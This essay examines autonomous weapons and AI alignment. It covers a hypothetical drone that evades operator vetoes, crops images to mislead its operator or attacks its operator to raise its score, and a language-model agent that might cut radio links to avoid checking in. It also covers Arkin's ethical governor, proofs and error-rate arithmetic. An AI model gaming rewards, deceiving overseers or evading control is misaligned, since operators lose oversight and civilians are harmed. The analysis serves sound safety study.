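Both penalties stop the drone from doing what the trainers penalised, but obedience never gets the highest score. A penalty lowers the score for one escape, while the vetoes still take away 30 points. Any escape that the trainers forgot and that loses fewer than 30 points therefore still scores higher than obeying.

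A competent engineer would probably change the drone's scoring. She might award points only for sites the operator has approved, so that killing the operator would earn nothing. But the drone also controls what the operator sees. If cropping the school out of the picture raises the approval rate from 70 to 90 per cent, the expected score rises from 70 to 90. She could instead award points for accepting a veto. At 12 points per veto, the drone scores best by proposing targets the operator is sure to reject, such as a school bus. At exactly 10, it gains nothing by evading a veto or by keeping its radio working. Soares devoted part of his talk to suspend buttons, and Hartridge and Walker-Munro likewise warn that apparently simple solutions may not work.

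The computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends a different approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He thinks that machines should be obliged to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Imagine a drone that gives a 70 per cent chance that destroying a site is worth 10 points to its operator, and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −40, because of a school nearby. An attack without asking then has an expected value of

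0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5,

so a drone with no operator should leave the site alone and score zero. If the operator knows about the school, asking first and accepting the answer is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The veto has become useful to the drone, and killing the operator would throw that away. However, this lasts only as long as the uncertainty does. A drone that became certain that the site was worth 10 points, rightly or wrongly, would gain nothing by asking. Someone also has to judge how bad it is to hit a school.

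The same arithmetic applies to systems without missiles. If the sedation system on the hospital ward got points for sleeping patients, a nurse who stopped the pump three times in ten would lower its score in the same way. It would score more by finding a patient whose nurse was at lunch, and a penalty for locking the nurse out would not stop it from silencing the alarm that calls her. This is good evidence against technical separation, at least for systems that can plan.

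### Effective, lawful and predictable

In a 2020 post for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre draws several technical parallels between autonomous weapons and AI alignment. One is that making an AI system effective may be much simpler than making it moral, ethical or legal. Aguirre thinks this gap may be larger for autonomous weapons than for any other use of AI. He suggests that building a lawful weapon may even be "AGI-complete", meaning as hard as building AGI.

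Feedback is probably part of the reason. A test team can count destroyed vehicles the same afternoon, but investigators may take months to establish whether a driver was a fighter or a man delivering flour, if they ever reach the place. Developers therefore get plenty of data on effectiveness and very little on lawfulness, so a system that learns from data will improve mainly in effectiveness. Chatbot developers have a milder version of this problem, since they find out at once whether a user liked an answer but may never find out whether it was true.

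But Aguirre's claim about AGI is too strong for autonomous weapons in general. A weapon doesn't have to apply the whole law of war by itself if people choose where it operates. A torpedo that attacks anything the size of a destroyer may be lawful to use in waters that civilian ships have left, though not in a busy strait. He may well be right about cities, where fighters and civilians share the same streets and the gap between an effective weapon and a lawful one is widest.

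Aguirre also draws a parallel about predictability. Commanders want to know what their weapon will do in a given situation, but once it has to fight other autonomous weapons, an enemy who can predict it can exploit it. If the weapon never fires on vehicles with a red cross, the enemy has a reason to paint red crosses on its trucks. Aguirre therefore expects a conflict between simple rules, which make a weapon predictable, and improvisation, which makes it harder to beat. Chatbot developers face a similar problem, because a published rule about what a model will refuse helps people who want to get around it.

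A weapon can sometimes be predictable to its owner but not to its enemy. A drone could vary its route at random while following strict, simple rules about what it may attack, so that its owner can predict whom it will kill but its enemy can't predict where it will come from. The owner could even predict the route if it depended on a secret number. But this works only as long as the enemy can't exploit how the weapon chooses targets. In a war full of decoys, the enemy often can, and the side whose drones ignore the decoys will tend to win. Commanders will then want drones that adapt their criteria for targets during the fight, even though the choice of target is the behaviour they would most like to predict.

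### The weapon that can disobey

The hardest of Aguirre's parallels is the dilemma of whether a weapon should be able to refuse unlawful orders. The ability to refuse makes a weapon less corrigible, but a weapon without it removes a human check on atrocity.

Some people doubt that the human check is worth much. *Intent alignment without moral alignment*, a forum post, cites the atomic bombs of 1945 as technology that did what its operator wanted and killed roughly 200,000 people, and human crews dropped those bombs. Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen who defends autonomous weapons, stresses that biases and negative emotions affect people's choice of targets and would not affect a machine's. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that the comparison is flawed and disputes the expectation that machines will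 be far more accurate than people. Heller is surely right that a machine will not shoot out of anger, but Hamilton's imaginary drone was dangerous without being angry. Soldiers may also refuse to commit an atrocity, even if they rarely do.

The law also leaves soldiers more freedom than "obey lawful orders, refuse unlawful ones" suggests. Shany (2025) argues in *Programmed to Obey* that the capacity to act beyond the letter of the law is central to the regulation of warfare, because the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. A sniper may let an enemy soldier finish washing in the river and go home, whereas a weapon that refused unlawful orders and obeyed all others would shoot him if ordered to.

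The dilemma looks less severe once designers separate refusing to attack from refusing to stop. They could let a weapon decline any order to fire but make it obey every order to hold fire, return to base or shut down. Researchers who want corrigible systems worry most about systems that resist shutdown, which this weapon would never do. Holding fire would sometimes let people die, such as when an officer switches off a gun protecting a hospital from incoming missiles, but these cases seem rare enough to accept.

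A more serious difficulty is that people who can correct a weapon can also stop it from refusing orders. If the commander on the spot can reset the software, a refusal delays him only for about as long as the reset takes. If only a ministry in the capital can reset it, a platoon may die waiting for the ministry to correct a mistaken refusal. Even if the weapon has better values, somebody still has to decide who may change them, as AI companies have to decide which of a model's refusals their customers can switch off.

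Most of a weapon's refusals could easily be mistaken. Suppose ten orders in every 10,000 are unlawful, and a weapon refuses nine of those ten but also 2 per cent of the lawful orders. It will refuse about 209 orders, about 200 of them wrongly. Officers who see that record will ask for an override, and will probably get one. The "ethical governor", a proposed software layer that would block unlawful attacks, has the same problem.

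### Weapons that do no planning

Most of the argument about vetoes applies only to a machine that can recognise that the vetoes come from its operator, compare plans and carry one out. An automatic gun on a warship, the Harpy, and a quadcopter whose software only recognises and ranks parked aircraft cannot do this, because they have no representation of an operator. Even a drone trained by trial and error would learn to prevent vetoes by attacking its operator only if its simulator included an operator it could attack, and engineers have little reason to include one.

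The damage is also more limited. A munition with one warhead and an hour of fuel can do only as much harm as that warhead can cause, and only within that hour. It can't copy itself, buy more fuel or persuade anyone to help.

Defenders of separation can add that a recogniser's mistakes are not alignment failures. Under Christiano's definition, a weapon that mistakes a combine harvester for a tank is incompetent rather than misaligned. Engineers dealt with torpedoes that went off course long before anybody wrote about AI alignment. If every error counts as misalignment, then so does a false alarm from a smoke detector when someone burns toast, and we learn very little from calling weapons an alignment problem.

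Asking whether a more capable system would still make a mistake helps show whether the mistake is an alignment problem. A sharper camera would often stop a drone from confusing harvesters with tanks. It wouldn't correct errors the drone had learned from commanders' approvals, and a better learner would copy those errors more exactly. Even the Harpy has a simple version of this fault. It attacks radar emitters, whereas its users want to destroy enemy air defences, so a better seeker would only make it more accurate against a civilian airport's radar. Its users deal with this by choosing carefully where to send it, an old military skill that requires no alignment research.

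The parallel therefore partly applies to weapons already in use. Specifying the right target is difficult for nearly all of them, and for those that use machine learning, the difficulty takes a form that alignment researchers would recognise. Few, if any, pose the problem of a machine that works around its operator.

Testing also differs for the two kinds of machine. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 engagements, an army needs about 30,000 tests without a wrongful attack, assuming the tests are independent and resemble real use. That is expensive, but possible in simulation for a recogniser with one narrow task. Charles Ovink, of the UN's disarmament office, told the UK Parliament's Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that it was not clear that anyone had proven methods for testing less predictable, more adaptable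 systems. He said that two runs of the same test may give different results, and that differences between the test environment and the real one can cause unpredictable outcomes.

A system that plans is harder still to test, because the testers have to imagine its options. If no test includes a communication tower, 30,000 clean results don't show what the drone will do when it finds one. Working out afterwards what went wrong may be no easier. Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a review that presents Christian's book as a cautionary tale for military lawyers and others, predicts that it would be formidably hard to identify the cause of a harmful output and then who should answer for it.

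### Language models that direct drones

Language-model agents make the planning half of the parallel much more relevant. In an agent, a language model works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions and responding to the results. Suppose an officer puts one in charge of 40 drones and types, "Clear the ridge of air defences before dawn, and check with me before each strike." The model's training data contain a great deal about radios, officers and chains of command. Even though no engineer put an operator into a simulator, the model could work out that permission arrives over a radio link and that waiting for it leaves less time before dawn.

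The points in the toy calculation would not describe such an agent very well, because developers don't reward general-purpose models for destroying missile sites and do train them to follow instructions such as the officer's request to check first. But the order combines a goal and a deadline with a condition that makes both harder to meet, and nobody can be sure that an agent will always respect the condition. In 2026 several AI laboratories' agents went beyond what the laboratories had authorised, though on computer networks rather than battlefields.

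A language model may also make targets easier to specify. An officer can tell it to stay away from the school, and it will usually interpret "away from" sensibly without an engineer having to define the distance in metres. But the engineer then has to place more trust in the model's interpretation. Designers also can no longer avoid the dilemma about disobedience. They never had to decide whether the Harpy should refuse an order, because it was too simple to understand one. A language model can refuse and give its reasons, and its developers have usually trained it to refuse some things already.

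A good reply from people who want to keep the problems separate is to lock the drones' weapons so that each strike needs a fresh code from the officer. If the agent cut the link or killed the officer, it could not fire, so its aims would matter much less. The agent could still mislead the officer about what was on the ridge, but that is a smaller problem, and a second source of pictures would help.

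However, the lock makes the drones semi-autonomous. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the UK Parliament's Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that military planners value autonomous weapons for reaching areas where remote control fails because communications are denied. The code could not get through there either. Without the lock, the officer has to rely on the limits he set before launch and on how the agent acts within them. The more freedom the agent needs for a mission, the more the mission's safety depends on the agent's alignment.

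## Attempts to build the laws of war into the weapon

An engineer who doesn't trust a weapon's decisions can add a second program that checks them before it fires. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried this between 2006 and 2009 with an "ethical governor", which was meant to block any attack that would break the law of war. If engineers can build such a program, they can put at least some values into a weapon, which would undermine the claim that weapons and AI values are technically separate.

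The US Army Research Office paid for Arkin's work. Communications of the ACM reported that he got $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Pentagon grants, and that he found the project "a hard sell". The project began with an online survey of soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the public. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin reported that 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. He took this as a sign that ethical behaviour may matter more than keeping a robot under human control. But the typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

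### How the governor works

The name comes from the mechanical governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor is software that sits between the program that decides what the weapon will do and the hardware that carries out the decision.

The process starts with a proposed attack. The weapon's perception software has given the target a label, such as "combatant", and a certainty between 0 and 1. Officers set a minimum certainty before the mission. If the certainty is below that minimum, the governor blocks the attack, and the weapon might move to get a better view.

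The governor then checks the attack against a list of prohibitions. Each is a logical statement, such as "the target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark", and the governor blocks the attack if any of them is true. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the software from one mission to the next. For each mission, officers also load prohibitions from the rules of engagement, which are a commander's instructions on when to use force.

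Even when nothing prohibits an attack, the weapon may carry it out only if an obligation requires it, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is not a good enough reason for a machine to kill, and that the obligations help to show who is responsible, because one person wrote them and another accepted them before launch. The requirement stops the weapon from firing at everyone it may lawfully attack, but it doesn't give the weapon a soldier's freedom to show mercy.

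The last step is an estimate of collateral damage. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches for a release position that breaks no prohibition and causes the least collateral damage. If even the best position causes more than the permitted amount, it tries a less powerful weapon. Officers rate the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table gives the highest permitted level of collateral damage for each rating: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5.

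Write *λ* for the certainty and *τ* for the minimum. Let *d(w, x)* be the expected damage from weapon *w* released at position *x*, and *L(m)* the highest damage that the table allows at necessity *m*. The governor permits an attack only if

*λ ≥ τ*, every prohibition is false, at least one obligation is true, and *d(w, x) ≤ L(m)* for some available *w* and *x*.

If any part of this fails, the governor suppresses the attack, reports which rule was responsible, and the weapon goes on with its mission.

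### A convoy between a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They gave the drone crude control software that proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In one scenario, the drone finds a small enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The convoy is inside the zone where the drone may attack, no prohibition applies to it, and the drone has orders to engage convoys. The convoy has a military necessity of 2, so the table permits only low collateral damage.

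The programmers had assumed that a bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a convoy like this, against 20 per cent for a Hellfire missile and 2 per cent for the drone's gun, so the search began with a bomb. The governor rejected one release position because the bomb would have damaged the hospital, which was prohibited. It also had to avoid damaging the apartment building, since that would have killed too many people. It eventually found a position that spared both buildings and permitted the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

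The software did what its designers wanted, and the law of war does sometimes allow an attack that will kill civilians. But the governor allowed this attack because someone had rated the convoy 2 and someone had entered "permissible" in the table under low damage. It did not work out for itself whether the convoy was worth a taxi driver's life. If that cell had contained "forbidden", the program would have let the convoy go. The team described the values in the table as purely hypothetical.

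Another scenario was based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. Its rule was cruder than the law. It protected anyone near a landmark, so enemies who learned of it could avoid attack by meeting in cemeteries.

All of this took place in a simulator. The simulation identified the vehicles, so no camera had to tell a taxi from an army truck, and the researchers listed accurate target identification as a major assumption of their work. Arkin's 2007 report, as quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The simulations show that a program can apply a list of rules to facts it already has, but not that a weapon could find out those facts itself.

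### The operator's override

An operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction:

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the attack | Does nothing | The weapon holds fire |
| Blocks the attack | Overrides | The weapon can fire |
| Permits the attack | Does nothing | The weapon fires |
| Permits the attack | Overrides | The weapon holds fire |

In Arkin and colleagues' design, a single operator can stop an attack immediately, but making the weapon fire against the governor's decision requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The software shows them each rule they are about to break, makes them tick it off, and sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override to fire, so that the system "can only err on the side of not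 firing".

That would be close to a weapon that may refuse to attack but must always stop when ordered. It would also avoid a fault in the table's logic, which treats an override as a reversal of the governor's answer. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it, so the weapon holds fire. A bus full of civilians then drives up, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the operator's override is still on, it now reverses a refusal, and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it again every time the governor's answer changed. Separate "fire" and "stop" signals, with "stop" always taking priority, would be safer.

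### Can a program apply distinction and proportionality?

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey thinks the governor leaves out the hard part. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) calls it a "back-end system" because it depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. He says robots lack three things they would need to apply the rule of distinction. The first is sensors that can tell civilians from fighters, and active fighters from those who are wounded or surrendering. The second is a definition of "civilian" that can be programmed, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The third is common sense about what is happening on a battlefield.

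Sharkey was too pessimistic about sensors. He thought even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years, but thirteen years later Ukrainian quadcopters were using onboard vision to pick out parked bombers. That task did not, however, require them to recognize surrender. Sharkey also wrote that the governor had no inference engine. The prototype had a simple logic interpreter, though it could reason only from the facts it was given.

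His point about common sense has held up better. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to the British parliament, Enemark argues that a machine that senses something the size and shape of a rifle has not judged who is carrying it or why. The man may be a shepherd, a policeman, or a fighter on his way to surrender. Enemark concludes that AI alone can never discriminate in the moral sense. This seems too strong as a prediction about what machines will be able to infer, especially since language models can now list many reasons why a shepherd might own a rifle. It is less clear that a drone could infer why a man is carrying one from 2,000 metres up, after watching him for 40 seconds.

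Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing a weapon and an aim point that reduce the harm, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where the right software might reduce the number of children killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is whether to strike at all. Arkin's governor searches for a solution to the easy problem but looks up the answer to the hard one in a table. A person therefore still makes the hard judgment, but makes it in advance, without seeing the particular situation.

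In a paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2017), Arkin concedes that ethical rules are usually abstract and imprecise, that they often conflict in particular situations, and that it is often unclear which should give way. He thought then that ethical software might be usable in battle in "a decade or two". In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls his research "baby-steps" and says he would support a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. His main reply is that robots should be judged against human performance. A robot wouldn't need a person's full moral faculties if it could follow the law more reliably than soldiers do in narrow, well-defined situations, and he believes that robots will eventually be able to do this and so spare civilians.

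It is a reasonable standard, but it also narrows his claim. Arkin has in mind wars between states, and says that his systems are not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. His reply to people who say such a robot is impossible is less convincing. He points out that people built supersonic aircraft and submarines, but there is no test for whether a strike was proportionate that is as clear as the test for whether an aircraft has broken the sound barrier.

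### Is a filter ethical?

Arkin also gave his system a variable called "guilt", a number that goes up whenever people tell the machine that it appears to have broken a rule. Once the number passes a set maximum, the weapon stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat. Suppose the owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating until the residents get hypothermia, and the authorities make him install a thermostat locked at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the authorities made the ethical decision. Sharkey says that a word like "guilt" implies an awareness of responsibility that the software doesn't have.

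He is right about the word, but a filter that reliably stopped unlawful attacks would be worth having whatever people called it. The governor's lack of moral understanding matters when a situation arises that the people who wrote its rules didn't foresee. A person who knows why hospitals are protected will probably hesitate over a school gymnasium full of stretchers, but the governor has no rule for that case.

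The philosopher Andreas Matthias raises a different objection, about who controls the filter. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calls such algorithmic morality "misleading and dangerous", and argues that comparing the ethical governor to a steam engine's governor hides a conflict of interest on the part of the robot's designer or operator. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work because the engine may otherwise wreck itself, whereas an army that is losing a battle may want its ethical governor to work less well. The army could lower the minimum certainty from 0.95 to 0.8 or raise a target's necessity from 2 to 4, and the governor would still enforce its rules perfectly. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias said that it would take an alternative universe to justify using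 autonomous war robots.

Arkin and colleagues respond to an earlier paper by Matthias on machines that learn and so behave in ways their operators can't predict. The ethical rules they propose are explicit, so people can read and correct them, and the rules don't change during a mission. This answers Matthias's problem well, but it doesn't remove the army's motive to loosen the rules. The records of overrides might help if the army kept that feature and the lawyers were prepared to act on them.

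The objection applies beyond weapons. A company that sells a chatbot also has commercial reasons to loosen its filters, and the people who write the rules are often the ones who want exceptions. The engineering also has uses beyond weapons. Arkin told Robohub that he meant the architecture to be general and was already adapting it for health care. UNODA describes the resulting small humanoid robot, which intervenes when the relationship between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver goes wrong. It uses rules from occupational therapy manuals instead of the law of war.

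So engineers can use the same kind of filter to restrain a drone and to protect a patient, which is evidence against a technical separation between autonomous weapons and work on AI values. But the filter is easier to share than the rest of the weapon. The therapy manual doesn't help a drone recognise a combatant, and most of the difficult problems in the weapon are outside the governor.

### DARPA's attempts to measure ethical behaviour

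Arkin's simulations tested whether software followed its rules in a few scenes, which falls far short of measuring how ethically a system behaves. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since funded two programmes that try to measure something closer to ethical behaviour.

DARPA announced the In the Moment programme in 2022 to study decisions on which trained people disagree. Its test case was battlefield medicine, where a medic with too few supplies must choose whom to treat first. The researchers set out to measure how closely an algorithm's choices matched those of a particular trusted person. They also planned to show medical professionals decisions without saying whether a human or an algorithm had made them, and to ask which decision-maker the professionals would delegate to.

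Some of the published work from this research is about language models. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. The scenarios test six attributes, including fairness and "moral desert", the idea that some patients deserve treatment more than others. They found that prompts could steer models such as Llama 2 towards a chosen attribute. Those models are now very old, and current ones would probably be easier to steer. But anyone who can steer a model towards moral desert can also steer it away. The experiment measured whether the model's choices matched a target, and people had to choose that target.

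ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) followed in 2024 and is closer to weapons. It aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a given military use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is to handle it. DARPA said the programme would not build weapons, and gave contracts to seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. By 2026, the programme appears to have made public mostly aims and methods rather than scores for actual weapons.

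A scale of difficulty would be useful even if nobody agreed on the right answers. Firing at a missile over empty sea is easier than finding a sniper in an occupied apartment building, and a general who could show that a drone had been tested only on the first kind of problem would have good reason to refuse to use it for the second. A readiness score is harder to interpret because someone has to mark the answers. If the examiners are officers from one army, a high score means that the system behaves as those officers would like. Gabriel raised much the same problem about whose values an AI system should follow.

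The two programmes are fairly strong evidence that technical work on autonomous weapons overlaps with work on AI values. A military agency is funding work that steers a language model towards an ethical attribute and measures the result, which is alignment research by any ordinary description.

### What a proof could cover

A machine-checked proof would seem to offer more than a benchmark, since it covers every case that its assumptions allow. Some limits on a weapon are well suited to proof. Suppose that an army wants a drone to attack only inside an area *A*, only before a time *T*, and only with an officer's approval. The specification is that, for every attack on a target *g* at place *x* and time *t*,

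*x* is in *A*, *t ≤ T*, and the officer has approved *g*.

A drone's estimate of its position is never exact, so its designers have to allow for errors. If the estimate can be wrong by 30 metres, the warhead can miss by 20 and fragments can fly 150, the software should accept only aim points at least 200 metres inside the boundary of *A*. Engineers could then prove that no fragment lands outside *A* as long as those three figures are right. The proof no longer applies if an enemy fakes the satellite signal and shifts the drone's estimate by two kilometres, because the navigation error is then far larger than 30 metres.

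Proofs about the other two limits also need assumptions. To prove that the drone obeys the time limit, engineers must assume that its clock works. They could prove that it never releases a weapon without a fresh approval code from the officer, if they assume that nobody has stolen the code. But this proof couldn't show that the officer had looked at the picture before sending the code, so it wouldn't guarantee informed human control.

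Researchers have built simpler systems of this kind. UNODA describes a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which constraints keep an undersea vehicle out of forbidden regions while it completes a search. In another project, British researchers use formal verification to check that software for unmanned civilian aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available, for instance when fuel is low. Such proofs cover what the software chooses given the information it has. If that information wrongly shows a field as empty, a proof that the software chooses empty fields won't protect the people there.

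A proof about a mathematical model of the drone cannot establish that a particular person is a civilian. Civilian status, unlike the drone's position, is not a physical quantity with a measurable error. An engineer can put "is a civilian" into the model, but the model then needs a rule that connects the camera's pixels to that phrase, and the only evidence for the rule is how often it has worked in the past. She could prove that the drone never fires unless the recogniser's score is above 0.99, and she might also prove that small changes to the image don't alter the label, but both proofs would hold even if the label were wrong.

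The Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that Enemark discusses, has limits like these. It can't operate beyond a set time or outside a set area. But he says it apparently isn't designed to deactivate itself if people unexpectedly come close to its target. Even if someone proved that the Harpy always stays within these limits, it could still kill a family who had stopped their car beside the radar.

Proofs also apply to one version of a system. Charles Ovink told the UK Parliament's Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that changes in data or algorithms after deployment can change how a system behaves. An army that updates its recogniser every fortnight would need to check each time that the old proof still covered the new software. This may be easy for a fence or a time limit, because those parts can stay the same, but the recogniser is the part the army most wants to update.

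### Ten combatants among a thousand people

Because recognition of combatants is a matter of statistics, it depends heavily on who is in front of the camera. Imagine a drone over a town where 1,000 people are out in the streets, 10 of them combatants. Its recogniser has a sensitivity of 99 per cent, which means that it flags 99 out of every 100 combatants. Its specificity is also 99 per cent, so it correctly ignores 99 out of every 100 civilians. On average it flags

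10 × 0.99 = 9.9 combatants and 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 civilians.

A person the drone flags is as likely to be a civilian as a combatant. If it attacked everyone it flagged, it would kill about ten of each, even though its makers could truthfully describe it as 99 per cent accurate.

The reason is that civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to one, so a small error rate among civilians produces as many flags as a high success rate among combatants. In general, let *b* be the proportion of combatants, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The proportion of flagged people who are combatants is then

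*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

The makers may never notice the problem in testing. If they test the recogniser on 500 pictures of combatants and 500 of civilians, it will flag 495 combatants and 5 civilians, and they will conclude that a flag is right 99 per cent of the time. If Arkin's governor uses that figure as the certainty *λ*, with a minimum of 0.95, it will let the drone fire. The correct certainty for the town is 0.5, and with that figure the governor would block every one of these attacks, using the same rules and logic.

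The law is fairly clear that a certainty of 0.5 is too low, because the 1977 protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt, so someone has to choose whether the minimum should be 0.9, 0.99 or higher. *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper about autonomous robots in general, is relevant to this choice. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in it that full alignment is impossible, so designers should ask which remaining risks are limited and justified enough to accept. They compare this with a playground, where a child may always fall but the builder can make sure it isn't onto concrete. The comparison works less well for weapons, because the civilians in the town get no benefit from the drone and never agreed to the risk.

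A soldier with the same error rates would also flag ten civilians, so the calculation doesn't show that machines are worse than people. Arkin's standard requires comparing machines with soldiers doing the same task, but good figures for soldiers are hard to find.

More information can change the result a great deal. If a second sensor were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both sensors would flag about 9.8 combatants and only 0.1 civilians. But sensors often make the same mistake, because a shovel can look like a rifle to both. If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's mistakes about civilians, both would flag nearly 5 civilians, and only about two-thirds of the people flagged twice would be combatants. What a person does, such as firing a mortar, can be better evidence than any number of photographs of him standing still.

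If two of the ten combatants are wounded and out of the fight, they are no longer lawful targets, but a recogniser trained on uniforms and weapons might still flag them. The share of flagged people who are lawful targets would then fall to about 40 per cent.

A far better recogniser would also help. For 99 per cent of the people it flags in this town to be combatants, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 tests without a wrongly flagged civilian, all in conditions like the town's.

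It may be easier to change where the drone operates. In a valley where half the people are combatants, the original recogniser is right about 99 per cent of the people it flags. Engineers can prove that the drone will stay in the valley, given their assumptions about its navigation, and this limit partly makes up for what they can't prove about the recogniser. The officer who draws the boundary still has to know who lives there and whether they have left.

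## Whether a weapon that always obeyed the law would still be wrong

Suppose three men are firing a mortar at a village from a hillside. A corporal with a telescope checks that they are fighters, that nobody else is near them and that none of them is trying to surrender, and then kills them with a guided missile. On the next hill, three other men are doing the same. An autonomous weapon that an officer launched an hour ago makes the same checks and kills them with the same kind of missile. Both attacks are lawful. Suppose also that soldiers kill the wrong people in 20 of every 1,000 such attacks, and the weapon does so in five.

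If everything wrong with the machine's attack is also wrong with the corporal's, then the moral objection to autonomous weapons is an objection only to unreliable ones. Engineers could in principle meet it by making weapons do what the law and their commanders require, which is a kind of alignment work. But if something else is wrong with the machine's attack, better behaviour won't remove it, and the moral question about weapons is at least partly separate from the question of how to make AI systems behave well.

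Enemark divides the arguments in this debate into those about outcomes and those about agency, meaning who or what makes the decision. People who care mainly about outcomes tend to be more open to autonomous weapons, while those who care about agency tend to think that only humans can make moral decisions. Enemark adds that opponents have also argued from agency because claims about future outcomes are hard to prove. The example of the two hills avoids the need for proof by assuming that the machine does better.

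### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. He asked who should answer for the war crime. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap: a machine does serious wrong, and nobody can fairly hold any person to account for it. His argument goes roughly like this:

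1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army of the weapon's limits, because a machine that learns may do things they could not predict.
3. It would be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders influence what the machine does but don't determine it.
4. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
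5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to be fully responsible for every shot but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial question is whether the weapon redistributes the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible. They think that some autonomous weapons will. Bridge safety is a similar case. If a government requires bridges to survive any flood likely in 500 years, and a worse flood destroys one, the engineer has done nothing wrong. Officials are responsible for setting that standard, but if it was reasonable, nobody is to blame for any deaths. A government could likewise set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks for a weapon and make people responsible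 for testing it and for respecting its limits. Simpson and Müller conclude that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons.

Soldiers also leave responsibility gaps of a sort. Suppose soldiers make 20 wrongful attacks, of which five are reckless, so a court could fairly punish someone, and 15 are honest mistakes. If the army replaces them with machines that make five wrongful attacks, and nobody is to blame for any of those, the number of wrongful attacks with nobody to blame falls from 15 to five.

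Sparrow's defenders can answer that a corporal who made an honest mistake is still the person who did it. A dead woman's brother can ask him what he saw, and a court can decide whether his belief was reasonable. After the machine's attack, there may be only a log file and several people who each did their job properly. Having no one to question is a real loss, but 15 more wrongful attacks in every 1,000 is a lot of harm to accept to avoid it.

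*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, describes how states might set a limit on risk. It adapts a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, so that the risk depends on the hazard (such as the size of the warhead), who and what is within reach of it, how vulnerable they are, and the available safeguards, such as a way to switch the weapon off remotely. Regulators would combine the likelihood of harm with its severity and compare the result with a community's "risk appetite", or how much risk it is willing to take to get what it wants. A very unpredictable weapon might then be acceptable under some conditions if it could do almost no damage.

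Blanchard and his co-authors admit that it is hard to say who the community is when the weapon crosses borders. Voters whose own soldiers stay safe may be willing to accept large risks to villagers in another country. A fair rule would presumably require at least that the machines put the villagers in no more danger than soldiers would.

As weapons improve, the responsibility gap shrinks because they do wrong less often and their commanders can predict their attacks well enough to be responsible for them. A weapon that always obeyed the law would never commit the war crime in Sparrow's example. His argument depends heavily on the machine being unpredictable, which engineers can work on, so it is less of an objection in principle than it sounds.

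However, progress on value alignment could widen the gap in responsibility. If a weapon has intent alignment, meaning it does what its commander wants, the commander is plainly responsible for the attack. A weapon with value alignment might attack a different target because it judged that fewer people would suffer. If it judged badly, the commander could say with some justification that the decision was not his.

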